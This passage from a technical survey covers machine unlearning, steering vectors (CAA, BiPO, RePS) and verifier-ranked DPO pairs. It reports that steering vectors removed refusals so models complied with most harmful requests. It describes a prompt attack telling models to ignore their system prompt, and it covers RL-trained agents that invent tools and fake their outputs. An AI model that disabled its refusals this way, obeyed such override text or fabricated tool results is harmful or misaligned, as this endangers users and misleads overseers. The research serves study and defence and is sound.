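### Rankings that depend on the averaging

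*OpenUnlearning* also compares eight unlearning methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. Privacy is high when tests for detecting training data give similar results for the unlearned model and a retrained one. The last column gives the ordinary average of the three scores.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
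|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

SimNPO ranks first of the eight methods by both the harmonic mean and the ordinary average. Gradient difference ranks last by the harmonic mean but would be second by the ordinary average. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of ranking produce very different orders. Two of the lead authors also created AltPO, but the ranking doesn't favor it.

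NPO's low overall score comes entirely from privacy. Its forgetting score is well above the retrained model's, which means it made the old answers unnaturally improbable, and a test can detect this. The tuning procedure may have encouraged this, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, which favors models that forget more than a retrained model would. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't have.

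Choi and colleagues followed the same protocol with Llama-3.2-1B and got a privacy score of 0.87 for NPO on Forget10. NPO's overall score was 0.69, close to the retrained model's 0.72. The overall scores in the two papers are on different scales, since the retrained model's overall score also differs, but its privacy score is 1.00 in both. A privacy score of 0.06 is therefore not inherent to NPO.

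Changing the optimizer can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In Choi and colleagues' tests on Forget05, NPO scored 0.54 and gradient difference 0.55 when both used AdamW. With the same losses and SOAP, an optimizer that uses the matrix structure of the weights, NPO scored 0.67 and gradient difference 0.61.

In short runs, NPO may hardly differ from gradient ascent. In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Forget05 for 500 steps. Gradient ascent raised the average loss per token on the forget set from 1.004 to 1.560, and NPO raised it to 1.561. Both methods damaged the retain set equally. A likely reason is that these runs had no retain loss and used AdamW, which cancels changes in the gradient's overall scale. NPO's fading weight then has little effect except to change how much each example counts relative to the others.

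### One task, three scores

Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on Forget05, Mekala and colleagues report 0.24, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. All three results are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU.

Inverting the test for 200 questions gives the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' curves that corresponds to each of these p-values. The first two gaps are approximate because those scores are averages over several runs.

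| Source | Forget quality, Forget05 | Gap | Model utility, Forget05 | Forget quality, Forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Mekala and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.405 | 0.53 | – |

The difference between 0.79 and 0.24 amounts to about seven questions out of 200. Both values pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

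Tuning probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results. Model utility before unlearning was 0.62 in both. Unlearning lowered it in Fan and colleagues' model but not in Mekala and colleagues' model, so the two teams chose different trade-offs between forgetting and utility. But every method Mekala and colleagues tested scored low on Forget05, including AltPO at 0.26. This suggests there is also a cause that isn't specific to NPO, such as settings chosen on another task or a different retrained model. The two papers' results also differ on whether Forget05 or Forget10 is harder.

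The stopping point and the random seed can also produce differences of this size. In the DiPO comparison, NPO's forget quality on Forget10 fell by more than half between its best epoch and its last. The 0.79 is an average of five runs, and the 0.24 is an average of three. Yao found that the forget loss after gradient ascent had a standard deviation of 0.20 across three seeds, which was a third of the average increase from training.

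The third score looks like a different kind of result. That model's gap was 0.42 before unlearning, so NPO narrowed it by only three questions. The p-value still rose more than tenfold, and word overlap with the old answers fell from 0.97 to 0.58. The model had apparently changed its wording without losing much of its preference for the correct facts. Gradient ascent kept a utility of 0.49 in the same paper, compared with zero in Fan and colleagues' experiment, so the training here was probably much milder. Baseline settings came from earlier work where possible and from a search otherwise. No method in the paper passed on Forget05, including the paper's own, which had a gap of about 0.30.

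A very low p-value shows that two models differ, but a high one doesn't show that they match, so 0.79 isn't necessarily stronger evidence of a match than 0.24. The standard test also assumes two independent samples, whereas in TOFU both models answer the same questions. This tends to make the gap smaller and the p-value higher than they would be with independent samples.

The test also compares whole distributions, so it can miss individual failures. On Forget05, a model can pass with a gap of 27 questions, and each author has only 20. A model could therefore pass by matching the retrained model on nine of the ten authors while retaining everything about the tenth. If the tenth were Hartmann, her deletion request would have failed completely.

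### Faults of the loss and faults of fine-tuning

Some of these failures come from the loss, since changing it helps. Methods that specify a new answer, such as AltPO and JensUn, produce much more coherent text than NPO and SimNPO, which also lack a natural stopping point.

Yao's method, H2DF, adds a stopping point. It uses similar texts outside the forget set to estimate how improbable an answer normally is for a model that hasn't trained on it, and it stops lowering the forgotten answer's probability once the answer reaches that range. In a test on news articles, 47% of the examples overshot the range at the chosen step, and an extra term that pushes them back reduced this to 30%. The method was also sensitive to the random seed, and in one of three runs, 93% of the examples had not reached the range when training ended. Yao warns that reaching the target range doesn't certify that the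 training data's influence is gone.

Other failures also occur with losses that make no comparison. Unlearning with gradient difference didn't carry over to new questions about the same scientific claims. Historical facts suppressed by gradient difference or by the KL version of refusal training came back after unrelated training. Like NPO, these methods fine-tune a model on a list of texts and check a loss on those texts.

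JensUn shows that some fine-tuning methods resist recovery better than others, but it doesn't solve the problem either. On RWKU, it still left 16% of the fill-in-the-blank questions about ten people answerable in at least one wording. When Singh and colleagues doubled the number of people without retuning, the share of ordinary questions the model could still answer rose from 6% to 17%. A better pairwise loss can make the unlearned model more fluent and preserve more of its other abilities, but there is little evidence so far that it stops the model from recalling a fact when the question is worded differently from the training data.

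## Training steering vectors and other edits to activations

The unlearning methods above work by training the model's weights. The pairwise loss can instead train a steering vector while the weights stay fixed.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, each token has an activation, a vector that the next layer takes as input and adds to. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. A steering vector v has the same number of entries. Steering replaces the activation h at one chosen layer with h + αv, usually at every token, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the vector. Steering changes a general behavior, so a vector that made a model decline to give personal details would affect questions about everyone, including Lena Hartmann.

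### Averaging activation differences

The older recipe for a steering vector involves no training. Its best-known version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses multiple-choice questions in which one option shows the target behavior and the other shows its opposite. The developer runs the model on each question twice, once with "(A)" appended and once with "(B)", and records the activation at the answer. The vector is the average difference:

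v = average of [activation at the target answer − activation at the opposite answer]

The two texts in a pair differ by only one token, so the subtraction removes most of what the question itself contributes.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in this method. One question comes from someone who has discovered buried gold and asks whether to keep it without telling anyone. Cao and colleagues appended the option to keep it, added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. CAA had therefore taken the activation at an answer that the model was about to contradict. Cao and colleagues saw this mismatch in every training example in their data on harmful requests.

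Steering vectors can also be computed by averaging activations from preference pairs. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) computes candidate vectors at several layers and token positions. It picks the one that points most strongly along the mean activation of the chosen responses, then rescales it to the length of that mean.

### BiPO: training only the vector

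Cao and colleagues instead train the vector on its effect on the model's output. Their method is called BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization). Each training example has a question, a response that shows the target behavior and a response that shows the opposite. The score is the log-ratio, as in DPO. The model in training is the original model with the vector added at one layer, and the reference model is the same model without the vector, so one copy of the weights serves as both. The margin depends only on the vector:

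Δ(v) = log-ratio of the target response − log-ratio of the opposite response

Training then goes as follows:

1. Set v to zero.
2. Draw a batch of four pairs.
3. Draw a sign d, either +1 or −1 with equal probability.
4. Compute the average of −log σ(d · β · Δ(dv)) over the batch.
5. Update v with AdamW and return to step 2.

The sign d appears twice in the loss. When d is +1, the developer adds the vector, and the target response is the chosen one. When d is −1, the developer subtracts the vector, and the opposite response is the chosen one. Training therefore optimizes the same vector for both adding and subtracting.

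Training starts at v = 0, where both signs give the same gradient, −(β/2) · ∇Δ, because the two minus signs cancel. The gradients stay equal as long as subtracting the vector has exactly the opposite effect of adding it. The random sign matters when the effects are uneven. Suppose adding a vector gives a margin of 20 nats, but subtracting it gives only −5. At β = 0.1, the two losses are 0.13 and 0.47, with an average of 0.30. A vector with margins of 12.5 and −12.5 has a lower average loss, 0.25, so training favors it.

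Cao and colleagues used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0005. For power-seeking, they made 20 passes through 642 pairs. They trained the vector at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B-chat, the layer that had worked best for CAA.

### What BiPO vectors changed

GPT-4 rated the steered answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behavior. The average power-seeking rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Adding the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together raised both ratings further than either vector did alone. The model agreed that NATO was a multinational rock band when the hallucination vector was added, but corrected the question when it was subtracted.

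BiPO vectors differed most from averaged vectors in tests on harmful requests. The unsteered model helped with none of the requests, and adding either of two kinds of averaged vector didn't change this. With a BiPO vector, the model helped with 73% of them. When an attacker added an adversarial suffix (text optimized to break the model's refusals), the unsteered model helped 16% of the time, and subtracting the BiPO vector reduced this to zero.

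Steering did little damage to general knowledge. On a sample of 1,710 MMLU questions, accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% when each of four persona vectors was added or subtracted. These differences are smaller than the sampling error of about one percentage point.

Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with DPO training of a LoRA adapter on the power-seeking data. Scaling the adapter's weights did not give the same graded control and produced a narrower range of effects. However, they trained the adapter for 2 epochs and the vector for 20. BiPO also randomly flips the vector's sign during training, which DPO does not do, so they never trained the adapter to work with a negative multiplier.

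*Steering Gemini using BiPO vectors* (Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results on production models. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10% on the first version of Gemini 1.5. Prompting was much more effective on the second version and the vectors no longer beat it, so the team ended the project.

*YaPO* (2026) attributes some of BiPO's problems to its dense vectors, in which each entry can mix several behaviors. It trains the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The paper reports faster convergence and more stable steering.

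### RePS and unlikely responses

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted vectors that add a concept to any answer, even when the concept is irrelevant to the question. One training pair responds to a question about minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The chosen response describes the houses in the vocabulary of casinos, and the rejected response is a plain list. An ordinary chat model would almost never write the chosen response.

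They suspected that BiPO's reference model was holding it back. For example, suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the plain one a log-probability of −80 and the steered one −200. BiPO measures changes from this starting point. At β = 0.1, its logistic weight has fallen to 0.05 once the margin reaches 30 nats, but the steered response is then still 90 nats less probable than the plain one. (AdamW rescales gradients, so the updates shrink less than the weight does.)

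Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), scores each response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. Let a_steered and a_plain be these averages with the vector added. The margin for adding the concept is

Δ₊ = w · a_steered − a_plain

where w is the larger of two numbers: 1, and the unsteered model's log-probability of the plain response minus that of the steered one. The loss is −log σ(Δ₊). The original model therefore still plays a part, because it sets the weight w, but w stays constant during training.

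In the example, w is −80 − (−200) = 120. The averages start at −2.0 and −0.8, so

Δ₊ = 120 × (−2.0) − (−0.8) = −239.2

The logistic weight is essentially 1, and it stays there even if training raises a_steered to −0.5 and lowers a_plain to −3.0, because the margin is still −57. The loss also pushes on the steered response 120 times as strongly as on the plain one. For a pair like this, the loss is therefore close to 120 times the ordinary language modeling loss on the steered response.

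The weight also makes the loss inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, an item's score doesn't depend on which item wins, so the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to one. In RePS, the weight multiplies only the chosen response's term. When the steered response is the chosen one, σ(−239.2) is practically zero. When the roles are reversed, w falls to its minimum of 1, the margin is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77. The two values add up to 0.77, so they can't be the probabilities of the two outcomes of one comparison, although the formula still works as a training loss.

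### Removing a direction

RePS has a second half, which trains the same vector to suppress the concept. BiPO does this by subtracting the vector, which suits a behavior with a natural opposite, such as seeking power or avoiding it. Apple trees have no obvious opposite, so RePS removes the direction instead:

h ← h − [max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²] · v

For example, let v be (3, 4) and h be (2, 1). Then h·v is 10 and ‖v‖² is 25, so the operation subtracts 0.4 times v from h and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. If h were (−2, −1), the inner product would be negative and h would not change.

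When the direction is removed, the plain response becomes the chosen one. The weight now depends on how much more likely the steered response was, and almost always equals 1. The total loss is the sum of the two halves.

Wu and colleagues also vary the strength of the vector during training. For the Gemma-2 models, they multiply the vector at each training step by a number drawn from the even numbers from 2 to 20. This made the results much less sensitive to the other settings.

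### Results on AxBench

AxBench is a benchmark for adding concepts to a model's answers. Wu and colleagues trained a vector for each concept on 72 pairs and tested it on new instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that leaves out the concept gets zero.

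The table gives the scores for single vectors. The language-modeling vectors come from ordinary training on the steered responses alone. The scores for averaging come from the original AxBench paper.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
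| Averaging | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language modeling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

RePS beat language modeling in all six columns, but prompting beat RePS in five. RePS closed about a third of the gap between language modeling and prompting at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and about an eighth on Gemma-3-27B. Wu and colleagues used a single random seed for the main results. Three repeats of the same configuration differed by up to 0.05, which is more than RePS's advantage over language modeling on either Gemma-3 model.

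RePS also scored lower than language modeling in two tests with LoReFT, which trains a low-rank edit of the activations at a few positions in the prompt. RePS scored 0.758 against 0.768 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, and 0.651 against 0.714 on Gemma-3-12B. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and on both Gemma-3 models, a single vector trained with RePS scored higher than both LoRA and LoReFT trained with the same loss. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.624, slightly below LoRA (0.633) and well below LoReFT (0.759).

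BiPO's scores were very low, and it did worse than averaging in three of the four columns. *Why Steering Works* (2026) implemented a BiPO-style loss on Gemma-2-9B and found results consistent with these. But the reference model may not be the main cause. RePS also differs from BiPO in its per-token score, its weight, how it removes the direction, and its varying strength. The BiPO vectors were always trained at a strength of 1. The learning rates in the search were at least 80 times the one Cao and colleagues had used, although training was much shorter. The tasks differed too, since Cao and colleagues steered chat models between two plausible answers to a question, whereas AxBench requires vocabulary unrelated to the question.

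For the same concept, the RePS and language-modeling vectors pointed in similar directions and favored similar output tokens. This fits the calculation above, in which a large weight turns the loss into something close to language modeling. When Wu and colleagues made the vectors too strong, RePS vectors tended to produce sentence fragments, while language-modeling vectors produced repeated words. The language-modeling vectors were also better at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

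### Suppression and attacks on the prompt

To suppress a concept, Wu and colleagues applied the trained vectors with a negative multiplier, although RePS training had removed the direction instead. The requests asked for the concept, and the score rewarded answers that left it out. A system prompt to avoid the concept worked best on every model. It scored 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.031 for RePS and 0.940 for language modeling. RePS also scored higher than language modeling on Gemma-3-12B, but slightly lower in all four tests on the Gemma-2 models.

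The ranking changed when the requests also told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test used 20 rules that the model had to avoid following, such as answering with emojis or only in Spanish. Programs checked whether most of the answers followed these rules. The prompt defenses put the instruction either before or after the request.

| Defense | Gemma-3-12B, ordinary request | Gemma-3-12B, attack | Gemma-3-27B, ordinary request | Gemma-3-27B, attack |
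|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the request | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the request | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Language-modeling vector | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| RePS vector | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The vectors also lost some of their effect under this attack, even though it targets the prompt and a user can't cancel a vector by writing text against it. In a second attack on Gemma-3-12B, the prompt contained up to 200 examples of answers that broke the rule. Against this attack, the RePS vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the request and much better than one placed before it. The vectors suppressed emojis or a foreign language well, but the past tense or double line breaks poorly.

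### Three vectors for refusal

Methods that produce different vectors may still affect a model in the same way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this on refusing harmful requests, a behavior that vectors control well. For both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, they made one vector by averaging, one by language modeling and one with a pairwise loss. The pairwise loss was the first half of RePS, without the removal step. They also used a constant to scale the difference that sets the weight. For Llama, the constant was so small that the weight stayed at 1, which restores a true difference of per-token scores.

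All three vectors worked about equally well, so the pairwise loss had no advantage here. Subtracting them made Gemma comply with 80% to 84% of harmful requests and Llama with 81% to 85%, compared with at most 2% before steering.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that the effect depends on. They treated the model as a network of connections between its components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the next token. To test a set of connections, called a circuit, they steered the model but reset every other connection to its unsteered value. In Gemma, about 10% of the 8,790 connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more between methods, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

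The vectors themselves were not very similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* also suggests that very different vectors can have the same effect. It describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to each other that all make a model write code. Wu and colleagues found much higher similarities between their RePS and language-modeling vectors, perhaps because they used the full weight.

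Cheng and colleagues also tested how the vectors act. In a transformer's attention step, one calculation determines which earlier tokens each token reads from, and another determines what information it copies. Freezing the first calculation at its unsteered values reduced steering's effect by 9% on average, while freezing the second reduced it by 64%. A refusal vector therefore mostly changes what information the model copies and has little effect on which tokens it reads from. Most of the effect also remained when the researchers set about 85% of the numbers in Gemma's vectors, or 96% in Llama's, to zero.

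The three vectors may share circuits partly because they share data. Cheng and colleagues trained the two learned vectors on examples of the models complying with harmful requests, which they generated by steering with the averaged vector. They also applied all three vectors at the same layer. Refusal may be unusually easy to steer, and averaging did far worse than language modeling on the concepts in AxBench.

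### A steering vector in a human trial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) used a BiPO vector as an experimental treatment. The vector made Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking, a trait that covers humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. Five multipliers from −1 to +1 varied the strength of this behavior. A vector is also harder for participants to override than a prompt. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, with no significant change in coherence.

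In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were to talk to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. The table compares results from the four-week trial for versions with positive multipliers and versions with negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
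| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |

The behavior changed linearly with the multiplier, but people liked moderately relationship-seeking models best and became most attached to them. The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

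Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like such behavior in the long run. This affects any pairwise loss that uses human rankings, because a judge who compares two responses once can't report how they would feel about the preferred one after a month.

### DPO as a shift in activations

BiPO adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Ordinary DPO can change every weight, but some researchers argue that it has much the same effect.

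Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO changes a model's behavior by nudging its activations in one shared direction, leaving its internal concepts largely intact. They start from the same geometry that helped explain likelihood displacement. For a single next token, a DPO step moves the final activation along the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured how far the final activation moved on each held-out prompt. The cosine similarity between these shifts and their average was mostly in the high 0.9s. Adding a preference direction to the original model's activations improved its ratings up to a point, but adding more made the text drift off topic. Subtracting the average direction from the trained model's activations made it behave much like the original.

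Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the geometry in this argument applies only to a single comparison between two tokens, and a different pair of tokens gives a different direction. For whole responses, the geometry is exact only at the position where the two responses first differ. The claim that all prompts share a direction therefore needs separate evidence.

The cosines provide some evidence of a shared shift, but they leave room for other changes. At a cosine of 0.97, the part of a shift perpendicular to the average is still a quarter as long as the part along it. That perpendicular part could contain whatever DPO changed for a particular prompt. The subtraction test adds less than it seems to, because if all the shifts nearly equal their average, subtracting the average must nearly restore the original activations. The output depends only on these activations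 and the unembeddings, which stayed fixed, so the original behavior must return too.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied activations from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured how strongly the base model then preferred chosen over rejected responses on 80 pairs. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and at one of those layers four directions in activation space reproduced nearly all of it. But the paper describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about DPO in particular.

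*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) studied DPO in four models. The neurons most associated with toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread over all the neurons in the feedforward layers. The paper also imitated DPO by shifting activations along a direction that represents toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did, without changing the weights. These findings are compatible because thousands of small changes can add up to a shift in one direction.

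One direction may be enough for toxicity, which is a single trait, but a fixed vector can't handle many concepts because it would add the same one to every answer. Jafari and colleagues instead used DPO to train one set of LoRA adapters for many concepts. They attached the adapters to the attention layers and named the desired concept in the input. On AxBench, with concepts absent from training, the adapters scored 1.51 with Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 with Gemma-2-9B, while prompting alone scored 1.05 and 1.24. These scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used different tests. The average shift in activations lined up with the vector from averaging for some concepts but not others.

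A fixed vector is also poorly suited to some preferences because it applies the same shift to every prompt. When Cheng and colleagues added the averaged refusal vector to Gemma-2-2B, the model refused every harmless test prompt, although it had complied with 99% of them before. Developers who use DPO for safety want a model that refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. A constant shift can achieve this only if the original model already separates the two kinds of request enough that the shift makes it refuse the harmful ones without also refusing the harmless ones.

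## Pairs ranked by an automatic check, and the link to reinforcement learning

In a steering experiment, someone has to decide which behavior is the target, but a program can rank many pairs without such a decision. It can compare an answer with a stored record, run code, or count how many claims in a text a web search supports. For example, if a model says in one sample that Lena Hartmann was born in Ulm and in another that she was born in Bonn, a program with access to the record can rank the two. But the program ranks samples only by the property it measures, and training on its rankings can change any other property of the text.

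### Correct solutions over incorrect ones

In mathematics, a pair usually consists of two worked solutions to the same problem, only one of which reaches the right answer. In iterative reasoning preference optimization, a method from 2024, the developer samples several solutions to each problem from the model being trained, pairs right ones with wrong ones, and trains the model with DPO plus a likelihood term on the right solution. The updated model then generates the solutions for the next round.

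In *InfiAlign*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a model's own failed attempts as the rejected responses and solutions from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, as the chosen ones. They first fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 92,000 worked solutions and one on 165,000. They then gave each copy hard problems in mathematics, code and science, judging difficulty by the length of the known solution. A larger Qwen model graded the mathematics and science answers, and a test environment ran the code. This produced 9,000 pairs for the first copy and 10,000 for the second. They trained each copy on its pairs for three passes at β = 0.1.

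| Benchmark | 92,000 solutions | Then DPO | 165,000 solutions | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.5 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.5 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 53.5 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 34.1 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
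| Average | 54.7 | 54.9 | 57.5 | 57.2 |

DPO hardly changed the averages. The first copy improved mainly on the 2024 AIME, while the second improved on the 2025 AIME and got worse on the 2024 one. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a five-point change is one or two problems. The abstract reports an average AIME gain of 3.89 points, but the table's figures work out to 2.6 for the first copy and 1.4 for the second. The clearest side effect was a loss of about three points on MMLU-Pro for both copies.

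The pairs also rank solutions partly by which model wrote them, as well as by correctness, because one model wrote all the rejected solutions and stronger models wrote the chosen ones. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model's style more like DeepSeek-R1's, whether or not the mathematics improves. Cai and colleagues chose stronger models because earlier work had found that solutions from much stronger models made better chosen responses on hard problems.

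A November 2026 proposal, still untested, would pair a faulty reasoning step with a local correction, so that the two texts differ only around the error. Such pairs would isolate the mistake more precisely, but near-identical pairs are also prone to likelihood displacement.

### More factual answers over less factual ones

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) scored answers with VeriScore. This program uses a language model to split an answer into claims, searches the web for each claim and checks whether the results support it. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

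They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fine-tuned it to reason before answering. To make pairs, they sampled ten answers to each question and picked the two with the largest difference in precision. They kept a pair only if the difference exceeded 0.1 and the two answers' lengths were within about 10% of each other. This left 3,700 pairs.

The condition on length was there because leaving out unsupported claims raises precision. If six of an answer's ten claims have support, deleting the other four raises its precision from 0.6 to 1 without adding a fact. The more factual answer in a pair therefore tends to be the shorter one, and models trained with DPO learned from this to produce much shorter answers.

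With matched lengths, DPO raised average precision from 45.0% in the original model to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 25.7. Matching the lengths removed one shortcut but didn't protect the overall quality of the answers. GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning alone.

Relevance is one quality that precision doesn't measure. An early experiment rewarded the model for factual, detailed answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

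### Correcting human rankings

Human judges can also prefer the wrong answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers a confident statement that Sydney is Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model to favor the false answer.

Their method, F-DPO, starts from an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini labels every response as factual or hallucinated, and the developer swaps the two responses in any pair where only the rejected one is factual. For pairs with a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one, the loss also gets an offset:

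loss = −log σ(β · (Δ − λ))

All other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments use a very large offset, λ = 100 nats. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 50 nats, the logistic weight is 0.993 with the offset and 0.007 without it. The offset at most doubles a pair's influence at the start of training, but it keeps that influence almost constant long after it would have fallen close to zero under ordinary DPO.

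Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained hallucinations deliberately generated with a language model. The table gives the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
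| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO beat DPO in all seven but left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training, although the paper describes consistent improvement over the original models.

On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the labels alone reduced DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the offset alone reduced it to 3.2%. On Qwen3-8B, the offset reduced the rate much further than swapping did, to 15.0% compared with 28.0%. One reason may be that the offset changes sign on a misordered pair, so the formula adds λ to the margin instead of subtracting it. This brings the pair's weight close to zero, so the offset without swapping effectively discards the pairs that would train the model to give false answers.

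GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so a model could score higher by making errors that GPT-4o-mini misses. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. TruthfulQA has fixed answers, so its results depend less on GPT-4o-mini. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

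About 10,000 of the pairs contained two hallucinated responses, ranked by the original preference. Leaving them out raised Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate from 0.8% to 2.4% but lowered Qwen2-7B's from 8.2% to 6.2%. Three of the five models did better with these pairs, and the other two did better without them.

### Admitting that a tool is missing

Models that act as agents can call tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. If the right tool is missing, the model should say so, but it may instead invent a tool and make up the tool's output. A developer can build pairs for this case automatically, because the prompt lists the available tools.

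In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests that each require one of 296 specific tools. They used two settings, one where the model had no tools and one where it had only an irrelevant tool. A typical request is for the current time in a named village, which a language model can't know by itself.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning to reason and then call tools doubled its reward on tool-use tasks, but also made it invent or misuse tools far more often. The same training without the reasoning step had a much smaller effect on both measures.

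To repair the damage, they used DPO with two kinds of pairs. When the tool was missing, the chosen response admitted this and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it correctly and the rejected one evaded the request. They included the second kind to stop the model from becoming passive.

| Model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Tool-use reward |
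|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
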